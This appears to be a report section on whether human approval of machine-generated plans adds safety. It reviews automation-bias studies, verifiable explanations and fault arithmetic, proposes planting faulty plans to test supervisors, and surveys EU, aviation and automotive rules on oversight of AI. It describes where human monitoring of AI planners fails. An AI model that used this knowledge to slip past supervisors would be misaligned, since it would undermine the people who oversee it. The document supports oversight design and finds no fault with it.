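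*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful when robots are waiting, but someone who approves the movement of hazardous materials shouldn't become more confident without becoming more accurate. A site therefore can't assume that a clear screen will make its supervisors better at refusing faulty plans.

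### How often people miss faults

Research on automation suggests that supervisors will miss many of the faults that reach them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, distinguishes complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring the automation too little, and it occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias occurs when people overlook a problem because a decision aid didn't report it, or when they follow the aid's wrong advice.

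Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A site therefore can't solve the problem by telling supervisors to be careful. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second approver may help less than managers expect.

Olson and Sarter (2001) studied human approval in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the person agrees. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught.

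*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, for example because it calls for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they failed to stop actions they should have refused. They did worst on implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected. In a typical case Olson describes, a pilot enters a new landing runway and the computer, in some aircraft, also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. Pilots tend to check for the change they asked for, so they often don't notice other changes. The approval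 screen should therefore list every effect of a plan, including the robot that leaves its charger.

A supervisor can look in the right place and still miss an error. In a simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the decisive information missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another, the software loaded each clearance automatically, which saved work but left pilots less aware of what the aircraft was doing, and so less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude.

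Making supervisors suspicious of the software may not help. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts.

Recent studies of AI show similar weaknesses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 low-confidence items, on which human judgment was most needed. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the rest, a gain that was not statistically significant. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

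*Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with AI coding agents, cites research finding that as developers reviewed more code changes written by agents, they approved a larger share of them and commented on fewer individual lines. Approval rates alone don't show whether the agents improved or the developers began checking less closely.

Some faults are invisible to the person approving an operation. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because the bugs were in the program's logic and many different internal faults can look the same from outside. Similarly, a warehouse supervisor who watches a perfect animation of the plan can't tell that the planner used last week's map.

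Few experiments have tested approval directly. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews studies of how much automation should reveal about its reasoning, and participants responded to proposals in only six of them (35%). The MAHALO project did present proposals to air traffic controllers, but its experiments measured acceptance, not whether controllers caught bad advice.

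### Making the check easier

People are more likely to check a proposal when checking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with a total of 731 participants. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, usually with 80% accuracy. In some versions it also showed its path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

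| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| They highlighted the path in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 cells | No clear effect |
| They highlighted the path in mazes of 50 by 50 cells | Lower |
| They wrote the path out as "left, up, right" and so on | No better than the suggestion alone |
| They coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | 0% among 15 participants |
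| They paid 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Lower |

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a highlighted path, so the path doesn't help much. In a large maze, tracing a highlighted path is far easier than finding one. Written directions contain the same information, but people have to transfer each step to the maze, and many don't bother.

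The blue path had the most striking effect, though the test was small and exploratory. But to colour the path, a program must first detect where the path crosses a wall, and a program that can do this can reject the suggestion itself. The result is therefore a better argument for leaving formal checks to programs than for giving people better graphics.

Designers can use the same idea to make the supervisor's remaining questions easier to answer. For example, it is hard to tell from a control room whether the map is still correct. It becomes much easier if the screen shows a live camera view of each aisle the robots will use, with the planned paths drawn on top.

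The effect of the bonus also matters outside the laboratory, because a supervisor whose managers count completed jobs has a reason to approve quickly. A well-designed screen may not outweigh that incentive.

About one suggestion in five was wrong in these experiments, and participants had practised with immediate feedback. Supervisors in a well-run warehouse see far fewer faults and may never learn which plans they should have refused, so they will probably check less than the participants did.

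*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze allows this, much as a certificate does, but a list of the factors that influenced the AI does not, because the AI can be wrong for reasons that sound plausible.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five cases the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes had been published, so the list is weaker evidence than an experiment.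 However, it includes the maze results of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which are experimental and support the same conclusion.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which is nearest. They expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help little, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would be enough. To verify that these paths are the shortest, however, the person would also need lower-bound certificates and a program to check them.

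### What people prefer and what makes them right

Many evaluations of explanations ask people which ones they prefer. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, recruited 130 people and analysed the answers of 127. Participants read two explanations of why a program had scheduled two meetings at certain times. In one group, 64% found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier to understand than one based on three people's. In the other, 81% found an explanation based on two people's preferences easier than one based on four people's. The study didn't test whether a shorter explanation helped people recognise a bad schedule.

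A short explanation can still be complete evidence. In an example from the same paper, the program's choice has a total cost of 2, while a single conflict brings the alternative's cost to at least 3. The program can leave out the alternative's other costs because they can only make it worse. An approval screen should not leave out assumptions in this way, because a plan can fail if any one of them is false. If there are too many for the supervisor to read, the designer should have a program check some of them rather than hide them.

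Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, measured both opinions and results. They asked 131 people without special training to plan a family's afternoon that had room for only some of 19 goals. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan was worth 27. One group could question a language model in their own words, while the other chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers.

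| | Language model | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best plan | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The group with the language model rated its explanations as significantly more helpful, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Within that group, people who asked more questions scored higher. This doesn't prove that the questions helped, because keen participants may both ask more and plan better.

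The software also interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, but the researchers didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. A supervisor could explore alternatives by asking the software questions, but the claim and the check result should still come directly from the checker.

Preferences can even conflict with performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of software that forced people to think before relying on an AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. People accepted both wrong and correct advice less often, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified targets with the help of drones. They performed better when a drone asked for consent, or acted unless they vetoed it, than when they worked by hand or with advice. Some still disliked the veto arrangement,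 and one wanted to "confirm first".

Designers should therefore test a screen by counting the correct decisions people make with it, both refusing faulty plans and approving good ones. Satisfaction surveys can show whether people will tolerate the screen.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

These invented numbers show how the checker and the supervisor affect each other. A supervisor decides on 300 plans in an eight-hour shift, which leaves an average of at most 96 seconds for each. One plan in 1,000 is faulty, so an average of 0.3 faulty plans reach the supervisor per shift. If the supervisor catches a share *c* of them, 0.3 · (1 − *c*) get through. A checker that removes 90% of the faulty plans reduces the average reaching the supervisor from 0.3 to 0.03 per shift.

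| Arrangement | Faults that get through per shift | One fault about every |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor catches 60%, no checker | 0.12 | 8 shifts |
| Checker alone | 0.03 | 33 shifts |
| Checker, and supervisor catches 60% | 0.012 | 83 shifts |
| Checker, and supervisor catches 20% | 0.024 | 42 shifts |

The last row allows for a supervisor who becomes less attentive because faults are now so rare. The site is then half as safe as it would be with the checker and an attentive supervisor, but still about five times safer than it was without the checker.

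A weak checker could bring no benefit, even though everyone would think the site had added a safeguard. If it removed only half of the faults and the supervisor's catch rate fell to 20%, then 0.15 · 0.8 = 0.12 faults would get through per shift, the same as before.

The table assumes that the supervisor is equally good at catching every kind of fault, which is unlikely. Suppose 90 of 100 faulty plans contain a collision and the other ten rely on an outdated map. A supervisor who catches 60 of the collisions and none of the map errors has a catch rate of 60%, but that rate drops to zero once a checker removes the collisions. A colleague who knows the floor well and catches eight of the ten map errors would then be much more useful, even without noticing any collisions.

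A supervisor who wrongly refuses 1% of good plans makes about three mistaken refusals per shift. With the checker and a catch rate of 60%, the supervisor makes only 0.018 correct refusals per shift, or about one for every 167 mistaken ones. Managers who see these figures may press the supervisor to refuse less often, which would lower the catch rate further.

### Does approval add safety or only assign blame?

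Supporters of human approval can point out that a checker does not test its own assumptions. A supervisor who crossed the floor ten minutes ago knows about the ladder, which a certificate for the old map does not cover. Even a catch rate of 20% means a fifth fewer accidents than with the checker alone, a large benefit if an accident could release toxic chemicals. The maze experiments also show that people refuse wrong proposals when they can easily see the error.

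Requiring a supervisor's approval can also improve safety before the supervisor makes a decision. Engineers have to write down their claims and assumptions, and the site has to work out what the robots will do after a refusal, both of which are easy to postpone when nobody has to be convinced.

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that a real supervisor does the checking. With the checker in place, only one plan in 10,000 is faulty, so a supervisor who approves every plan unread is almost always right. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when a person expects it to do better than they would. By that standard, a supervisor who stops reading is behaving sensibly. Fok and Weld also call it "arguably naive" to believe in meaningful human oversight where explanations only produce blind trust.

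If the supervisor isn't checking the plan, approval mainly records who is responsible. Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a pilot is legally and morally responsible for the flight but can't always override the automation. Even a pilot with a working override can be in this position if the automation's reasoning is too complex to assess. In one study he cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight planning aid that didn't account for where hazardous weather was heading. A warehouse supervisor who has 20 seconds to judge a plan for eight robots is in a similar position, and will take the blame for a fault that hardly anyone could have found in that time.

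Critics can also argue that approval makes a site less safe. Managers who believe a person checks every plan may see no need for a door sensor or a better checker.

The dispute depends largely on facts that people at a site can establish. Approval adds safety if the supervisor has relevant information that the program lacks, has time to use it, and can refuse without being penalised. On the published evidence, the critics are probably right about a supervisor who approves 300 machine-checked plans a shift from a control room. The supporters have a much better case if the supervisor approves five plans and can inspect the operation in person.

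This suggests asking for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* finds that oversight of every action by an AI agent is "already showing strain", and lists other measures, such as reviewing whole plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions. In the invented warehouse, the checker could release routine plans and send the supervisor only the 20 most unusual ones per shift, such as those that use a recently changed part of the map. If the supervisor caught 60% of the faults among these 20, this would be safer than reviewing all 300 plans and catching 20% of the faults, as long as the 20 contained more than a third of the remaining faults. If they contained two thirds, one fault would get through about every 56 shifts instead of every 42.

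A site could also drop approval and rely on the supervisor to step in when something looks wrong, but deciding when to intervene is also hard. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods call this the dilemma of management by exception.

### Testing the supervisor's contribution

The most direct test is for the site to occasionally insert a faulty plan among the real ones and record whether the supervisor refuses it. Hahn and Hansman (1992) used this method in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, deliberately sending pilots unacceptable clearances and recording whether they noticed. Waiting for real faults would take too long, because with the checker in place only about 20 would arrive in 670 shifts. The site might also never learn about the ones that did no damage.

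Twenty planted faults are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 20%. If the site takes eight or more catches as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong about 3% of the time when the true rate is 20%, and about 2% of the time when it is 60%. Twenty are too few for a precise estimate, because a supervisor who catches 12 could have a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%.

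The test needs some care:

- Most planted faults should be of a kind that the checker can't detect, such as a wrong destination or an outdated map. Planted collisions show only whether the supervisor could replace the checker.
- A planted plan must never run. A separate program has to block it even if the supervisor approves it, and the site should test that program first.
- Supervisors should know that the site plants faults, but not when. They should also know that the purpose is to test the arrangement, or they will treat every unusual plan as a trap.
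- Planted faults change what they measure. With one per shift, the supervisor sees about one faulty plan in 300 instead of one in 10,000, which may well improve attention. That is a good reason to continue, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting goes on.

Refusal rates are easier to collect but easy to misread. Almost all plans are good, so a supervisor who refuses almost none may be doing an excellent job. The site should therefore compare refusal rates for faulty and good plans. A supervisor who refuses 60% of planted faults and 1% of good plans can tell them apart, while one who refuses 5% of each could be choosing at random. The site should also record what happens after a refusal. If the same plan usually comes back unchanged and a manager approves it, the supervisor has no real power to refuse.

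Decision times can show that a supervisor is approving plans without reading them. If the screen takes 20 seconds to read and most approvals come after two seconds, the supervisor can't be considering the assumptions. Long decision times are harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have been on the phone. The site can learn more by checking whether decisions take longer when an assumption has changed since the last plan. Because pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure, the site should also compare catch rates in quiet and busy hours.

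If supervisors miss most planted faults, more training is unlikely to be enough. The site can reduce the number of approvals, make the assumptions easier to confirm or have a program check more of them, and then repeat the test. If the catch rate stays close to zero, the site should stop counting approval as a safeguard. In the invented warehouse, it would then have to plan for a fault every 33 shifts and decide whether that rate is acceptable without a person in the process.

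## What regulations and standards ask for

A site whose supervisors miss most planted faults may want to stop asking them for approval, but the law may still require human oversight. The rules and standards below mostly require evidence about the product and a person who can intervene while it runs. None of them requires a checkable certificate with each plan.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about the product | What it asks during each operation |
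|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A design that people can oversee effectively | That a person can override or stop the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Proof that the machine meets the safety requirements | Where relevant, an active link to a supervisor |
| EU specifications for AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 | Evidence about data, performance and the human role | Monitoring in service |
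| DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330, for aircraft software | In use | Reviews, tests or proofs | Nothing beyond what the approved design does |
| ISO 26262, for cars | In use | Reviews, tests or proofs | Nothing beyond what the approved design does |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

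1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much,
3. interpret its output correctly,
4. decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output,
5. interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A certificate can help with the third requirement, and a certified way to stop helps with the fifth. But a provider can also meet these requirements without certificates, for example with clear instructions, a good display and a stop button.

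Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify the result before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. For all other systems, the oversight has to match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Approving every plan is one way to achieve this, and watching the robots, ready to press the stop button, is another.

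The requirement on over-reliance is weak because people need only be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and research has found that instructions don't prevent it. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording without improving decisions. The requirement for effective oversight gives an authority a stronger basis for checking compliance, and a provider could offer as evidence the share of planted faults that people catch.

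Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

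A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without complying with Article 14.

A planner can count as AI even if it has learned nothing from data, because the Omnibus's list of AI types for assessment bodies includes systems based on search and optimisation. Whether it is high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component, which is a part that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure endangers people or property. An unchecked planner for heavy robots probably meets that definition. If an independent checker blocks every dangerous plan, the manufacturer could argue that only the checker is a safety component because a planner fault no longer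 endangers anyone, but the definition doesn't settle whether that argument works.

### Supervisors of autonomous machines

Article 14 won't apply directly to warehouse robots. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the technical requirements apply to products only through the law for their sector. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

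The Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. It may therefore apply without the AI requirements for up to 18 months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this gap and attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The general safety requirements apply throughout, as EUROGIP notes, and they already cover supervisors in some detail.

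The consolidated text on EUR-Lex defines a supervisor as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. This person doesn't have to watch all the time. The machine must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function", a remote link through which the supervisor receives information and gives a limited set of orders:

- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
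- The link must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work.
- The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention.
- If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Approving a plan from a control room amounts to a remote start, so these conditions probably apply to it. The supervisor would need cameras or a direct view in addition to the segment pictures, which show where the robots should go but not what is happening on the floor. The list of permitted orders also seems to rule out letting the supervisor redraw a robot's path over this link. If the supervisor refuses a plan, the planner would have to produce the next one.

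The regulation also limits how far a site can rely on human approval for safety. The control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor gives orders remotely, so a manufacturer can't leave out obstacle detection just because somebody approves every route. The machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risks require it. The enclosure also supports a certificate's assumption that nobody is on the floor, which otherwise depends on the supervisor's confirmation.

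In the regulation, "certificate" means something much broader than evidence for one plan. In an EU type-examination, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the design documents and specimens of the machine. The resulting certificate covers a type of machine for up to five years. In another procedure, unit verification, the certificate covers a single machine.

After a type-examination, the manufacturer has to report every change that may affect conformity, and such changes need additional approval. An independent checker could make this easier, because if it would stop any unsafe plan, the manufacturer has a good argument that a new version of the planner doesn't affect conformity. A new version of the checker clearly might, so the manufacturer would still have to report it.

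### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The examples in the last column don't come from the paper.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
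| 1 | Assists a person | Proposing a turn that the controller may issue |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Issuing the turn while the controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Controlling a sector alone |

Human approval of each proposal belongs at level 1, but EASA doesn't treat having a human "in the loop" as sufficient at any level. The paper suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A controller could not realistically check a long proof in the last minute before a conflict.

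EASA has partly turned these ideas into draft rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and opened a three-month consultation. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal prepares the industry for levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. An EASA rulemaking document lists the affected regulations, including those on air traffic management and controllers' licences. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements. On 3 June 2026, EASA also published a proposed third issue of its guidance.

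As with machinery, the AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. When the Commission adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation law.

The passage in EASA's paper most relevant to certificates concerns AI tools that approved organisations use. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for purpose. If people rely on the outputs for safety without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The first provision comes close to accepting the argument for certifying algorithms, but the word "may" leaves the decision to the authority, and the passage doesn't cover software that runs on the aircraft.

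### The US position and the joint standard

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within existing aviation safety rules and to introduce AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It treats AI as a tool, so responsibility stays with people. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. An authority can assess a learned system once, before approval, but a learning system can change until the evidence used to approve it no longer applies.

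A US standard, ASTM F3269, comes closer to the designs in which a checker monitors a planner. It covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft with a function too complex to verify by the usual methods. The standard requires evidence about the monitor and the backup, and the monitor tests the aircraft's behaviour in flight. The complex function doesn't have to supply a justification for its commands.

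The US-based SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in early 2025. The first issue concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze. A new standard is necessary because nobody can trace the individual numbers in a neural network to written requirements, as developers normally can with each part of a program. The draft therefore calls for evidence about the product: the training data, the learning process and the finished model.

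### How software standards treat proofs

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The number of objectives rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. They include checking that the requirements are consistent, that the code meets them and that the tests exercise all of the code.

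The DO-333 supplement explains how developers can meet some of these objectives with formal proofs instead of reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound. Developers must also state and justify every assumption in the analysis. This requirement would have been useful for the LiDAR monitor, whose proof relied on limits that the untrusted controller supplied. Some tests on the actual computer are still necessary, because a proof about the code doesn't show that the hardware runs it correctly.

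DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. DO-178C asks for qualification only if a tool replaces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. The required tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the strictest, to 5:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
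| Miss an error, when developers also use the tool's result to skip other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a planner on the ground computes a table of emergency routes, which then becomes part of level A software. If nobody checks the table, the planner needs TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the standard for the aircraft's own software. If a separate checker verifies every property the table must satisfy, the planner may need no qualification. The checker then needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developers also use its result to skip other checks. This greatly reduces the qualification work, but only if the checker covers every property. If it tests only for collisions with terrain, an error in the fuel calculation could go undetected, and the planner would need qualification for that part.

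### An early test of the question

The rules for tools apply before the aircraft or car is in use. The EU project UnCoVerCPS aimed to go further by having a car verify each new manoeuvre while driving. Its software computes every place that other road users could reach and checks that the car stays clear of those places. Each manoeuvre is paired with a braking manoeuvre, and the car starts a new manoeuvre only after verifying both, so it brakes if it finds no new safe plan.

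In 2019, Camus examined whether such a car could satisfy ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and SOTIF, a specification that was new at the time. SOTIF covers dangers that arise without any fault, such as when a camera works as designed but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

There was no general answer, because certification covers a whole vehicle, including sensors and brakes that the project didn't study. Traditional standards also assume that engineers can specify the right response to every input, which they can't do for a neural network that recognises objects. Camus considered perception probably the weakest link for safety, and verifying manoeuvres doesn't fix perception errors.

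The assessment rated online verification both "high potential" and "problematic". The method could keep the car safe in situations that no test had covered. But most of the project's techniques were far from mature, and for several of them nobody could guarantee how long a computation would take, so a correct result might arrive too late, after the car had passed the junction. Camus also observed that many engineers struggle to write the formal properties that a verifier needs, because they are more comfortable describing how a system should work than what it must achieve.

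Camus distinguished development tools from tools that run in the car. ISO 26262 grades a development tool by whether its errors could affect safety and how likely they are to be detected. If detection is very likely, the tool needs no qualification, even if its errors could be dangerous. A planner whose output always goes through a reliable checker could benefit from this rule in the same way as under DO-330. But software that verifies manoeuvres while the car is driving counts as part of the car and has to meet the standard for embedded code.

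The main recommendation was to separate comfort and performance from safety, as Simplex does. The safety functions should use simple physical equations, mature tools and calculations with a known maximum running time. A certificate checker fits this description well because engineers can write exact requirements for it even when they can't for the planner.

### What an unverified planner still has to satisfy

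Under these standards, a verified checker reduces the evidence required for the planner but rarely eliminates it. On an aircraft, both are part of the approved system. ARP4754, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets designers assign a lower assurance level to one function if an independent function contains its errors. But if a combined failure would be catastrophic and one function is at level A, the other normally still has to reach level C, so a planner with no assurance would not qualify.

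The designers also need to show that the planner and the checker are independent and that the same wrong requirement hasn't gone into both. They also have to show what happens if the planner fails often. If the checker in a warehouse rejects nine plans out of ten, the warehouse stays safe but gets little done. If the checker on an aircraft keeps rejecting plans, the aircraft may run out of fuel, so the planner's reliability is also a safety matter.

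A manufacturer can make certificates compulsory by including them in the design it submits for approval. If the safety documents specify that the robots move only after the checker has accepted a plan, a robot that moves without an accepted plan no longer matches its documents, and the authority can treat this as a fault in the product. A buyer can do something similar by putting the requirement in the contract.

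Certificates could also help with record-keeping. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the Machinery Regulation requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year. Neither requires proof that a decision was right. But if the site stores each certificate, the task data and the checker version with the log, an investigator can rerun the check after an accident and find out whether the plan, the checker or an assumption was at fault.
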